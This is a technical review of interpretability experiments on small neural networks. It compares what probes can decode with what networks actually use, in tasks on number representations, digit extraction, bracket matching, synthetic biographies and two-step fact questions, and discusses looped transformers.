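| Second model | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 31 |

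The strength of the wave with period 2 depends only on the gap between the average odd value and the average even value. That gap is 1 in both models. In the first model, a cut at 0.5 separates odd from even perfectly. In the second model, odd and even values alternate along the line, and the best single cut classifies five of the eight values correctly. Fu and colleagues prove that the wave can be arbitrarily strong even when no linear classifier does noticeably better than guessing.

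They also state that the wave is necessary. Without it, the odd and even averages are equal, so a fitted logistic regression, the kind of probe they used, gives every number a 50% chance of being odd. This applies to the fitted probe but not to every possible cut. For example, if three even numbers had the values 0, 0 and 3 and three odd numbers all had the value 1, both averages would be 1, but a cut at 0.5 would classify five of the six correctly.

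The LSTM resembles the second model. Its wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's, but its representations of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that the groups for different digits overlapped.

### What makes the last digit readable

In the crossed experiment described earlier, the spikes were almost identical in all six combinations of architecture and optimiser, although the last digit was easier to decode in some than in others. LSTMs with 4 and 12 layers both failed, so depth wasn't the cause. Adding residual connections raised the LSTM's score from chance (0) to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd against even, on the same scale as before.

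Fu and colleagues tested what the training text contributes by removing different kinds of information from it while keeping the transformer design and optimiser the same. The spikes remained in every case listed in the table.

| Condition | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible at once | 77.2 |
| Only 64 tokens visible at once | 72.0 |
| One number visible at once | 45.0 |
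| Only two tokens visible at once | 40.6 |
| Sequences of numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies preserved | about 0 |

The frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce the spikes. A readable last digit also requires information about which words and other numbers appear near each number. (Strictly, only the last two rows change the text. The others restrict what the network can attend to, which makes them changes to the network's access to the data.)

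Decoding of remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance in these small models but improved in some much larger ones. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 84 for modulo 7 and 92 for modulo 9.

#### Addition with one token or several

In the earlier addition experiments, transformers trained on multi-token numbers developed readable remainders with both optimisers. With single-token numbers, the vectors depended on the optimiser and the random seed. With AdamW, one seed grokked and the other never generalised.

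In a cleaner comparison, Fu and colleagues kept the length of the numbers fixed. They trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenisers, one that splits numbers into groups of three digits and one that keeps most of them whole. Only the first produced the spikes at 2, 5 and 10 and the readable remainders, which is good evidence that the split itself causes them.

Changing the number base changed which remainders a probe could read. Networks trained in base 10 encoded remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 encoded them modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 the probes failed, and the spikes fell at seemingly arbitrary frequencies. The researchers point out that 10 and 15 each split into factors with no common divisor, while 16 doesn't, so base-16 addition can't be broken into smaller independent problems. But the prime 113 doesn't split either, and Nanda and colleagues'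 network added modulo 113 using a handful of arbitrary-looking frequencies. The base-16 networks might also be adding by rotation, in a form that probes for remainders would miss.

#### What the study says about use

Fu and colleagues did not delete or patch the periodic features, so their results concern what a probe can read. They list Nanda and colleagues' paper among those that inferred modular structure from Fourier spikes. This seems unfair, because that paper also deleted the frequencies and measured the effect on performance.

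Only one experiment bears on whether the models use the remainders. It gave further training on six-digit and nine-digit addition to two models from the table, one trained on ordinary text and one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. The model trained on ordinary text learned much faster, as expected if readable remainders help with addition. But random replacement also removes everything else the text could teach about numbers, such as which ones are larger, and any of that might explain the difference. Deleting only the remainder directions before the further training would be a more direct test.

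## Intermediate steps that can be decoded but are bypassed

Probes can find all the intermediate values of a correct algorithm inside a trained network, in roughly the right order, even when the network's answer depends mainly on something else. Two experiments from 2026 found this by changing what the network could read from those values.

### Extracting a digit

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B. The position D counts from the right, starting at 0. The answer is

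digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15.

| D | Power, 16ᴰ | Quotient, 255 / 16ᴰ | Rounded down | Answer, modulo 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

The networks had ten layers, and their inputs were numbers N up to 999 and bases B from 2 to 30. Three networks with different seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of N and B that were not in the training data.

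Linear probes recovered every column of the table. At the position that holds D, R² reached 1.00 for the power after the first layer and 0.96 for the quotient, rounded or not, after the third. The best R² for the answer was 0.94, at the output positions after the last layer. A regression on the plain values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 for the power, 0.50 for the quotient and 0.33 for the answer. These results are consistent with a network that works through the formula one step at a time.

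But probes also did well on untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as on trained ones. Darade and Thorat measured how far training closed the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score. At the best layer for each variable, training closed 98% of the gap for the power and 89% for the answer, but only 33% for the quotient.

A random network can plausibly hold a quotient because its attention mixes the digits of N and B into the D position, and its MLPs then produce many arbitrary combinations of them. In base 16, the quotient can also be predicted accurately without division, because it equals N when D is 0 and never exceeds 63 otherwise. A variable that equals N when D is 0 and zero otherwise predicts the quotient with an R² of about 0.995 over all the base-16 questions in the task.

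### What the output positions receive

Darade and Thorat first tested what the answer depends on by blocking the output positions from attending to the D position in some layers.

| Layers with the link blocked | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 73.1 |
| 1 to 3 | 55.9 |
| 5 to 10 | 99.8 |
| 3 to 10 | 91.0 |
| 2 to 10 | 35.1 |
| All | 32.1 |

The link matters most in layer 2, where the output positions read the D position's state after layer 1. The quotient was already highly decodable from that state, so these figures can't show whether the link carries the quotient or only D itself.

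Patching can show whether the link from the D position to the output positions carries a quotient that the network uses. If it does, taking the D position from a prompt with a different N or B should change the answer. Darade and Thorat ran the network on one prompt, the source, but in every layer the output positions read the D position from a run on another prompt, the donor. Everything else came from the source. The examples in the table are for a source with N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, whose answer is 15. The percentages are averages over all the prompts tested.

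| Change in the donor | Donor's own answer | Outputs that matched the source | Outputs that matched the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, e.g. to 100 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| B, e.g. to 10 | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| D, e.g. to 2 | 0 | 0% | 99.84% |

So the only information from the D position that affects the answer along this link is which digit to report. This is better evidence than an ablation with no effect, because a backup copy elsewhere could explain that result.

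Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention links that would be enough for the task. Keeping about 28% of the links between positions preserved 93.4% accuracy. In that set, N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes, and 17 of the 18 links found in any of the three networks appeared in all of them. The network must combine the three inputs at the output positions, but Darade and Thorat did not work out how. It may well compute a quotient there. The experiment rules out only that the network computes the quotient at the D position and passes it on.

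### Depth and distance in strings of brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* applies similar tests to balanced strings of several types of brackets. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so after ( [ { } the only legal closing bracket is ]. The depth at that point, meaning the number of brackets still open, is 2. The researchers also probed for the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

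The networks were two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer, trained on strings with 20 types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. They chose the right closing bracket at least 98% of the time, even when the matching opening bracket was ten or more places back. On the widest network, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with depth and only 0.35 with distance. The distance probe had a larger squared error than always guessing the average would, so distance can hardly be called decodable. In four harder versions of the task, which had more types of bracket, deeper nesting or both, R² for depth was between 0.71 and 0.89.

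Deleting depth made no difference to accuracy in the harder versions. In the original network, deleting two distance directions had no measurable effect, while deleting two random directions lowered accuracy by 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting eight distance directions lowered it by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random ones. But when the researchers blocked the second layer's attention to the matching opening bracket in the harder versions, accuracy fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link.

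#### Before and after the match is found

The probes read the output of the last layer, and the deletions appear to act there too. By then attention has already found the matching bracket, and only the final matrix is left. The deletions therefore show that this matrix doesn't need depth or distance to choose the closing bracket, but not whether either variable helped attention find the match.

An appendix to the paper suggests that they did help. Attention computes each weight by comparing two vectors, a query from the position receiving information and a key from the position supplying it. When the researchers removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 with eight directions and by 0.89 with 32. They report no comparison with random directions for this test, so some of the fall may be general damage, but they conclude that attention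 probably uses the decoded information. The claim that this information is "not necessary in the residual stream" therefore applies to one late stage of the network, and is much weaker than a claim that the network does not use it.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, give further reason to think that depth is used. They trained almost the same architecture on the same bracket language and found that the first layer calculates the depth at each position. The second layer then attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. In ( [ { } the current depth is 2, and the last bracket to open at depth 2 was [, so the answer is ]. When the networks made mistakes on strings nested more deeply than any in training, they tended to attend to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. This fits the account,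 because the attention vectors strongly encode whether a depth is odd or even.

If the bracket networks work the same way, the second layer's attention uses depth, which then remains in the network without being used again, like the current sine in Wu and colleagues' networks.

Knowing the depth also helps little on the accuracy measure, which covers only places where a closing bracket comes next and so depends mainly on predicting the bracket's type. Depth matters more for predicting whether a bracket can close, since none can at depth 0 and one must at the maximum depth.

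Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, used a task whose output does depend on depth. Brackets of different types may overlap, so ( [ ) ] is legal, and the network has to list every symbol that could come next. It should include ")" only if at least one "(" is still open. When Singh deleted a single depth direction just before the output, the share of strings the network got entirely right fell to almost zero. Accuracy at individual positions fell less, because one mistake spoils a whole string. Deleting a random direction had no effect. A late deletion can therefore detect depth when the output needs it. The difference from the other bracket networks probably comes from the task, but Singh's network also had one layer instead of two and a different training loss.

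#### The agreement task

The bracket study's last experiment replaces brackets with simple English sentences. Each has a subject and up to three extra nouns in prepositional phrases, as in "the dogs near the house". At the end, the network must predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. Transformers of the same design were at least 99.2% accurate for every number of extra nouns. On three of four seeds, blocking the second layer's link from the verb's position to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. The fourth network also got the subject's number through its first layer, and failed when the researchers blocked the links in both layers.

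A probe could decode the number of extra nouns in familiar kinds of sentence but failed badly on unfamiliar ones. The paper presents this as the same dissociation in natural language, but the researchers don't report deleting that variable, so the experiment doesn't show that the network leaves it unused.

### Many attention patterns for one task

Attending to the matching bracket is only one way to solve the bracket task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer transformer can solve it while attending equally to every earlier position. It can do this if matched pairs cancel. For example, each opening bracket can add 1 to a counter for its type and depth, and its partner can subtract 1 from the same counter. After `( [ { }`, the curly brackets have cancelled, leaving "(" at depth 1 and "[" at depth 2. The MLP then only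 has to pick the deepest remaining bracket.

Blocking attention to the matching bracket would also ruin the cancelling solution, because "[" would disappear from the total. So the large drop in the bracket study doesn't by itself show that attention singles out the match. But blocking other links could also harm a cancelling network, for example by leaving "}" with nothing to cancel it. In the bracket study's networks, blocking random links had only a tiny effect, and 98% or more of attention went to the matching bracket. Together, these results are evidence against cancellation in those networks.

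Wen and colleagues then trained small transformers on strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four levels deep. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend neatly to the matching bracket. To measure how much attention patterns varied, the researchers compared pairs of networks with different random starts by summing the squared differences between their attention weights on one string. The average was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

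When they replaced the first layer with a fixed one that passes on only each bracket's type and depth, the figure fell to 0.24. This changed the architecture but not the task, which suggests that much of the variety came from what the first layer was free to compute. The patterns were still unpredictable, because changing the learning rate or the way the fixed layer encoded type and depth produced quite different attention.

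It isn't clear why the clean pattern was normal in one study and rare in the other. The studies differ in the number of bracket types, the depth of nesting and the amount of training. Even in the bracket study, one seed produced a network that did the matching in its first layer instead of its second. An experimenter who blocked only the second layer's link in that network could have concluded that the match didn't matter.

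### Values that come free with the input

Some intermediate values are decodable simply because an input determines them. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² + b modulo 113. Linear probes decoded b² with 100% accuracy from early in training onward, even though the answer does not involve b².

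A probe can decode b² even if the network never computes it. For example, if the network has a separate unit for each possible value of b, the probe can map the unit for 5 to 25, the unit for 6 to 36, and so on. The probe has then learned the squares itself, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes memorised random tags.

Circuit probing tries to use the network's own weights to compute the variable. It freezes the weights and searches for a small set of neurons in one layer whose combined output is similar whenever the variable has the same value. A simple classifier is then given one example of each value and has to classify the rest. For b² it scored 54.9%. Each square other than 0 comes from two numbers, so a classifier that recognised only the numbers in its examples would score about 50%. The network apparently did not compute b².

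Circuit probing also gave different results from linear probing for a², which the network does need. Linear probes found a² almost from the start of training, so they could not have shown when the network learned to square a number. Circuit probing accuracy rose gradually and passed 90% before 10,000 passes through the data. The network generalised by about 17,500 passes.

Deletion wrongly suggested that the network used b², the opposite of the error in the bracket study. Lepori and colleagues removed all linearly decodable information about b², which lowered accuracy throughout training. But this also removed much of the information about b, which the network needs to compute the answer. In a separate test that swapped candidate variables between runs and checked whether the answer changed accordingly, b² never affected the output.

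The most informative case is a variable that depends on both inputs. To compute a² − b², a network could subtract the squares or multiply a + b by a − b. Linear, nonlinear and circuit probes all found the squares but not the sum or the difference. The ordinary probes might have found the squares only because the network represented a and b, but that would not explain why they failed to find the sum and difference. Their absence is therefore good evidence that the network subtracted the squares. It isn't conclusive, because a search for neurons can also fail for technical reasons, and Lepori and colleagues warn against using circuit probing to prove that a real-world system does not compute something.

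### What might put the unused steps there

These experiments separate what a network represents from what it uses, but most of them reveal little about why the unused values are present, because they barely vary the architecture or training. Darade and Thorat trained one five-layer network alongside their ten-layer ones, and it behaved the same way.

The untrained baseline is the best clue to why the quotient can be decoded. Much of the decodability was there before training, so that part must come from the architecture, the starting weights and the way the task presents its inputs. Training added to it, possibly through circuit sharing. Darade and Thorat suggest that the weights that help the output positions combine N, B and D may also produce related quantities at the D position. Giving the output positions separate weights would test this.

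The training data may explain why the output positions do not use the result. Darade and Thorat presented N, B and D in all six possible orders, and the D position has access to both N and B only in the two orders where it comes third. A network that relied on a quotient computed there would fail in the other four, whereas the output positions always come last and have access to all the inputs. If this is the reason, a network trained with D always in third place might use the quotient it holds at the D position. This experiment would be easy to run, since only the order of the inputs would change.

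#### Extra steps before the answer

One would expect some transformers to use intermediate steps because of their architecture. Before answering, they take several extra steps, each time feeding the network's last internal vector back in as its next input. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained such a network on chained arithmetic modulo 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 7, it must compute 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and then 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which is 42 modulo 50. The intermediate value, 13 in this example, could be decoded at all six extra steps.

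Liang and Pan changed the second input, which made the intermediate value wrong, and then patched in activations from the correct run. Patching the first extra step restored about 80% of the answers, patching the second restored about 70%, and patching later steps restored none. When they instead let the answer position attend to only one of the steps, any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth steps therefore hold a usable copy of the value, and patching them probably failed because the earlier steps still supplied the wrong one. The fifth and sixth steps are the only ones where both tests suggest that the network keeps the value without using it.

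Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, varied both the architecture and the training. They trained GPT-2, a small pretrained language model, to follow links through a graph or solve arithmetic problems. In one version the extra steps feed back into the network, and in another they are fixed learned tokens with no feedback. The standard curriculum replaces written reasoning with extra steps stage by stage, and the mixed curriculum sometimes draws examples from other stages. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the extra steps and after their removal.

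| Feedback | Curriculum | Graph, with steps | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with steps | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Standard | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| No | Standard | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Yes | Mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

On the graph task, earlier researchers had decoded what looked like a search, with probability gathering step by step on the nodes that lead to the target. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern without feedback, so feedback can't be the cause. The mixed curriculum reversed the pattern even with feedback, which suggests that the pattern comes from training. Yet under the standard curriculum, removing the steps barely affected the answers, with or without feedback.

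On arithmetic, the intermediate steps mattered far more with feedback than without it under the standard curriculum, so the architecture affected how much the model used them. With feedback and the mixed curriculum, removing the steps improved accuracy. Aswal and colleagues did not train a model without feedback on the mixed curriculum, so we can't tell how far the effect of feedback depends on the curriculum.

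## Stored facts that a network cannot draw on

The digit and bracket networks held values that they did not use to compute their answers. A network can also fail in the opposite way, by storing a fact that it needs for an answer but cannot access. Two groups of experiments on synthetic facts produce this failure. In the first, varying the training text or changing the order of training mostly removes it. In the second, the usual remedy is to make the network use the same layers twice.

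### Biographies a network can recite but not use

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) uses 100,000 invented people with six attributes each: birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and employer's city. In the basic dataset, each person has one six-sentence biography that gives the attributes in that order and includes the person's name only in the first sentence. A program picks each sentence from about 50 templates.

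They trained a transformer from scratch on all the biographies until it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half the people and tested it on the other half. The training data included the biographies of the people in the test but no questions about them. The network answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly.

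Varying the biographies changed this dramatically.

| Biographies per person | Accuracy on held-out people (%) |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One, in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five, reworded, in the standard order | 41 |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70 |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6 |

The architecture and training settings were the same in every row. Training was also equally long, so the network saw each fact about as often whether the text stated it in one version or five. This is good evidence that the lack of variety in the text caused the failure.

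#### Where the fact is stored

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained nearly linear probes on the last layer, at the positions just before each attribute. When the network had trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until the position just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. When the network had trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, probes could decode all six attributes almost perfectly before the first one appeared, when the network had processed little more than the person's name.

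Because the order is fixed, the network can predict the employer without linking it to the name. By that point it has read the person's birth date, birth city, university and subject. These have about 400 billion possible combinations, so together they identify a person practically as well as the name does. But a question contains only the name. This also explains why the network did best on birth dates, at 33%, since the birth date comes straight after the name.

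In a second test, the network read only a person's name, and a probe was trained to predict the person's attributes from the network's last layer. Across the datasets, the probe's accuracy closely tracked the network's accuracy on questions. In the basic dataset, the network can recite a fact that the probe cannot decode from the name. The probe could have missed a link to the name in an earlier layer. But fine-tuning all the weights did not help the network answer questions about held-out people either, even when it had 682 million parameters and had read each biography 1,350 times.

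#### Changing the order of training, or other people's biographies

Changing the training regime instead of rewording the data also works. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people with the biographies from the start of training, accuracy on questions about the other half rose to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. The architecture and the set of texts were unchanged. The biographies appeared less often in the mixture, so extra practice at reciting them can't explain the improvement.

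A network can learn to answer questions about people who each have only one biography if it also trains on varied biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the training data, and fine-tuned the network on questions about these added people. Accuracy on the original people, who each had one biography with its sentences in random order, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding books and Wikipedia articles instead did not solve the problem. The network seems to learn a general way of storing biographies and to apply it even to people whose biographies don't require it.

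The evidence about architecture is weaker. A Llama-style transformer gave similar results to the GPT-2-style one. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a transformer to fill in missing words, letting each position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. It did well on birth dates and subjects but struggled with the other attributes, even with varied biographies. They attribute this to the training objective, because a missing city is easiest to guess from the state next to it, so training does little to link the city to the person. That is plausible, but they changed the attention and the objective together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

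### Two-step questions

In the second group of experiments, the network can answer a direct question about a fact but cannot use the fact as the second step in answering a longer question. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 2,000 entities, each with 20 random links to other entities, or 40,000 facts in total. A two-step question consists of an entity and two relations. For example, "Ana, teacher, birthplace" means "Where was Ana's teacher born?"

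The training set contained every fact as a one-step question. It also contained 273,600 two-step questions, all built from 95% of the facts. The other 5%, which I call reserved facts, never appeared in a two-step question during training.

An eight-layer transformer learned the training questions in about 14,000 steps. Until then, it got at most 9.2% of new two-step questions right, even when they used only the 95% of facts that were not reserved. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of the questions using only those facts right, another case of grokking. Its accuracy on two-step questions built from reserved facts was still zero after two million steps. Larger networks showed the same pattern.

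#### One question, layer by layer

Suppose Ana's teacher is Ben, and Ben was born in Oslo. The table follows "Ana, teacher, birthplace" through the mechanism that Wang and colleagues found.

| Layers | At "teacher" | At "birthplace" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "teacher" | "birthplace" |
| 1 to 5 | Attention brings in "Ana", and the layers look up her teacher: "Ben" | The vector still represents "birthplace" |
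| 6 to 8 | No further lookup | Attention brings in "Ben", and the layers look up his birthplace: "Oslo" |

The network processes the direct question "Ben, birthplace" differently. Layers 1 to 5 look up the answer, and layers 6 to 8 only convert it into an output.

The network must therefore store Ben's birthplace twice, once in the lower layers for the direct question and once in the upper layers for the two-step question. A transformer shares its weights across positions but not across layers, so the upper layers cannot use the lower copy. Training creates the upper copy if it includes a two-step question that ends with this fact, such as "Cleo, sister, birthplace", where Cleo's sister is Ben, but it includes no such question if the fact is reserved.

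Wang and colleagues supported this account with patching. They replaced the layer-5 vector at the first relation with the vector from a run with a different relation, and measured how often the answer changed. The effect was very weak when the network had only memorised the training questions, and grew strongly as it learned to generalise. They also applied the network's final matrix to the layer-5 vectors to see which token each one most resembled. With reserved facts, the intermediate entity ("Ben") and the second relation both appeared, as they did with the other facts. The network still could not answer, although it had completed the first step and stored the second fact.

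Training does not copy every fact into the upper layers, because upper copies of the reserved facts would add to what the network stores without reducing the training loss. Two full copies of the facts would still take only 80,000 stored items, compared with 313,600 for memorising every training answer. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and Wang and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the network generalise sooner.

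#### Why comparisons work

The same kind of transformer did learn to compare reserved facts. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes and asked, for example, which of two entities was older. The lower layers look up both values at once, at different positions, and the upper layers compare them. Only the lower layers use the stored facts, so one copy of each is enough. This fits the explanation for the two-step failure, but the experiment changes the task, so it doesn't test the architecture directly.

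### Using the same layers twice

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the upper layers (5 to 8) the same weights as the lower layers (1 to 4). The network then learned to answer two-step questions with reserved facts, though much more slowly than with the other facts.

Sharing also halves the number of distinct weights, which might itself matter. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues provide the controls needed to rule this out. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), they trained looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times, on a dataset of the same design.

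| Network | Distinct layers | Layers applied | Two-step questions with reserved facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, four layers | 4 | 4 | Fails |
| Ordinary, eight layers | 8 | 8 | Fails |
| Four layers, run twice | 4 | 8 | Learns to generalise |

The looped network has as many layer weights as the first network and does as much computation as the second, so neither the number of weights nor the amount of computation explains its success. Running the block four times instead of twice reduced the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000.

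The starting weights matter as well as the architecture. Kohli and colleagues set some of them to zero so that each block initially left its input unchanged. On questions with longer chains, looped networks with ordinary starting weights gave very mixed results, and five random seeds of one design behaved quite differently from one another.

#### Which step fails?

The two-step questions above used two reserved facts, so either lookup could have caused the errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested each lookup separately in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. An ordinary eight-layer transformer eventually got over 80% of questions right when only the first fact was reserved, but almost none when only the second was. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) had described a similar progression in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, in which models first memorise, then handle new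 combinations of familiar facts, and then handle questions that include less familiar ones.

Kohli and colleagues suggest that the first lookup may also happen too late. In their ordinary eight-layer network, the intermediate entity became decodable only from layer 7 onwards when the facts were reserved, which left too few layers for a second lookup. This differs from what Wang and colleagues found at layer 5. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the missing upper copy is the main problem, at least after long training, because a late first lookup should also cause errors on questions in which only the first fact is reserved.

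Zhang and colleagues also blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. Blocking it from the relation to the entity had little effect on direct questions, but blocking it between the two relations in two-step questions reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

Sharing weights gives the upper layers the missing facts, but those layers can use the facts only if "Ben" reaches them in a suitable form. Zhang and colleagues compared the layer 5 vector for an entity that is an intermediate result with the layer 1 vector for the same entity when it is part of the input. The cosine similarity of the two vectors (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular) was about 0 in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one. So sharing weights also seems to push the network to represent an intermediate result in the same form as an input.

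#### Longer chains

*DiscoLoop* (2026) found that plain looped transformers partly solved new two-step questions built from familiar facts but almost completely failed on three-step ones. It attributes this failure to the need to pass information cleanly between loops one more time, and gets better results by feeding back a discrete token embedding along with the continuous vector.

The training data may also be part of the reason. *DiscoLoop* used only one two-step question for each fact that could appear in such questions. Wang and colleagues used 7.2 and found that a higher ratio of questions to facts made generalisation faster. Kohli and colleagues used about 7.5 questions per fact at each length and introduced longer chains gradually. They trained a looped network on chains of up to 16 steps, and it could then answer questions of up to 24 steps if they ran the looped block more times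 than in training. Too many extra runs made the answers worse.

### Can training fix the architectural problem?

Zhang and colleagues also repaired an ordinary network without sharing any weights. After normal training, they fed layer-5 vectors for an entity and a relation directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to output the answer. They did this for every reserved fact, alternating with normal training so that the network didn't lose its other abilities. The network was never trained on two-step questions with reserved facts, but its accuracy on them improved substantially.

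This means the ordinary architecture can hold the second copy, but normal training does not push the network to store it. The repair, however, requires knowing which layers lack the facts and what form their inputs take.

Zhang and colleagues tried two further training methods to find out what weight sharing contributes. Both feed the ordinary input vectors for one-step facts straight into the upper half of the network. The table gives approximate accuracy in per cent.

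| Network | Only first fact reserved | Only second fact reserved | Both reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | over 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra training of the upper half on one-step facts | 6 | 100 | 4 |
| Each half trained separately on one-step facts | 25 | high | 15 |
| Shared weights | 80 to 97 | 97 | 60 to 84 |

(The ranges reflect different figures for shared weights in the paper's main results and an appendix.) Teaching the upper half the facts repaired the second lookup, as the missing-copy explanation predicts, but badly damaged performance when the first fact was reserved. Sharing weights avoided most of this damage, possibly because one set of weights has to handle both lookups in a common format.

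#### Changing only the data

One surprising repair changes only the training data. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained networks on one-step facts and no two-step questions. They then added examples in which the network is given an intermediate entity, such as "Ben", and has to output the same entity. In the simplest version of the task, with only one possible first relation, adding these examples was enough for nearly perfect accuracy on two-step questions. The repair worked in transformers in the style of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma.

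However, accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose to nine. Lin and colleagues explain both results with a one-layer model that adds up a set of scores from each input token. The extra examples link "Ben" as an output to "Oslo", and training then spreads this link to "Ana", which also leads to "Ben". "Ana" then raises the scores of both "Ben" and "Oslo", and the relations determine which kind of answer scores highest. The model can therefore answer "Oslo" without looking up Ben's birthplace. With nine first relations, "Ana" leads to several answers, and the model presumably can't distinguish them well using this shortcut.

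GPT-2 showed similar patterns of scores and a similar decline, so it may use much the same shortcut. If so, the extra examples correct the answers without teaching the network to take two steps.

A network can also avoid this problem by writing down the intermediate answer. Once it has written "Ben", that word is part of its input, so the lower layers can look up his birthplace using the copy of that fact they already store. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) reports that even a two-layer transformer can learn a two-stage circuit when training includes the intermediate step.

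### Can architecture fix the training problem?

Nobody seems to have tested looped transformers on the single-wording biographies, and there isn't much reason to expect looping to help. Looping lets the upper layers look up whatever the lower layers can, but in networks trained on these biographies, no layer seems able to look up the employer from the name.

Restricting attention might work better, and it would leave the biographies and the objective unchanged. If the network could attend only to the name and the current sentence when predicting an employer, it would have to link the employer to the name instead of relying on the birth date, university and other earlier attributes. If it could then answer questions about held-out people, the original failure would depend on what the architecture lets the network attend to as well as on the lack of variety in the text.

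## Which conclusions hold in large language models

When a network is trained on invented biographies, researchers can easily restrict what it attends to and retrain it. They can rarely do this with a large language model, partly because of the cost but also for other reasons.

### Why a direct test is difficult

Rofin and colleagues could use the rules of Othello to determine which squares were unneeded. Nobody can do the same for ordinary text, because nobody has an optimal predictor of English. Researchers usually work around this by asking narrow questions with known answers, such as whether a statement is true, so that they know what the question requires. But the model learned its weights from a great deal of other text, and a variable that is irrelevant to the question may have been useful for predicting that text.

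Retraining large language models is expensive. In a later part of the series that Allen-Zhu and Li began, Allen-Zhu trained 64 language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch. One 8-billion-parameter run on a trillion tokens cost about $100,000. At that price, testing two architectures under two training regimes, with three seeds for each combination, would take 12 runs and cost about $1.2 million. A run on synthetic tasks costs 100 to 1,000 times less than one of those 64 runs.

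Most researchers therefore study finished models, and they can learn little about a model's history by intervening on it after training. Rofin and colleagues' ratio Q has the same limitation.

### Architecture comparisons

Allen-Zhu's 64 runs are a good test of whether small synthetic experiments predict how large models compare. In earlier experiments in the series, networks with under 100 million parameters had performed better with "Canon layers", which add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it. The results also suggested that these layers would remove most of Gated DeltaNet's advantage over gated linear attention, a simpler recurrent design.

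Both predictions largely held. In all four settings Allen-Zhu tried with transformers, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them in average score across 13 benchmarks. Gated DeltaNet led the simpler design by up to 1.1 points without Canon layers, but the two were within 0.3 points of each other with them. Most of these differences had been too small to detect at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic studies. A toy result that does not show up in a medium-sized model may therefore still show up in a larger run.

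These comparisons measure performance, so they don't show whether the architectures hold different unused representations. The comparison of number features across architectures comes closer, but its models had only about 300 million parameters, and it did not test whether the models used those features.

The runs are also relevant to the idea that a recurrent network must carry forward information that a transformer can reread. Allen-Zhu gave each model five sentences stating people's birth years, mixed them with unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one of the years. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the 8-billion-parameter recurrent models were 94.9% to 98.2% accurate and the transformers were at least 99.5% accurate. With 2,000 tokens, the best recurrent model fell to 68.2%, while both transformers stayed above 97%.

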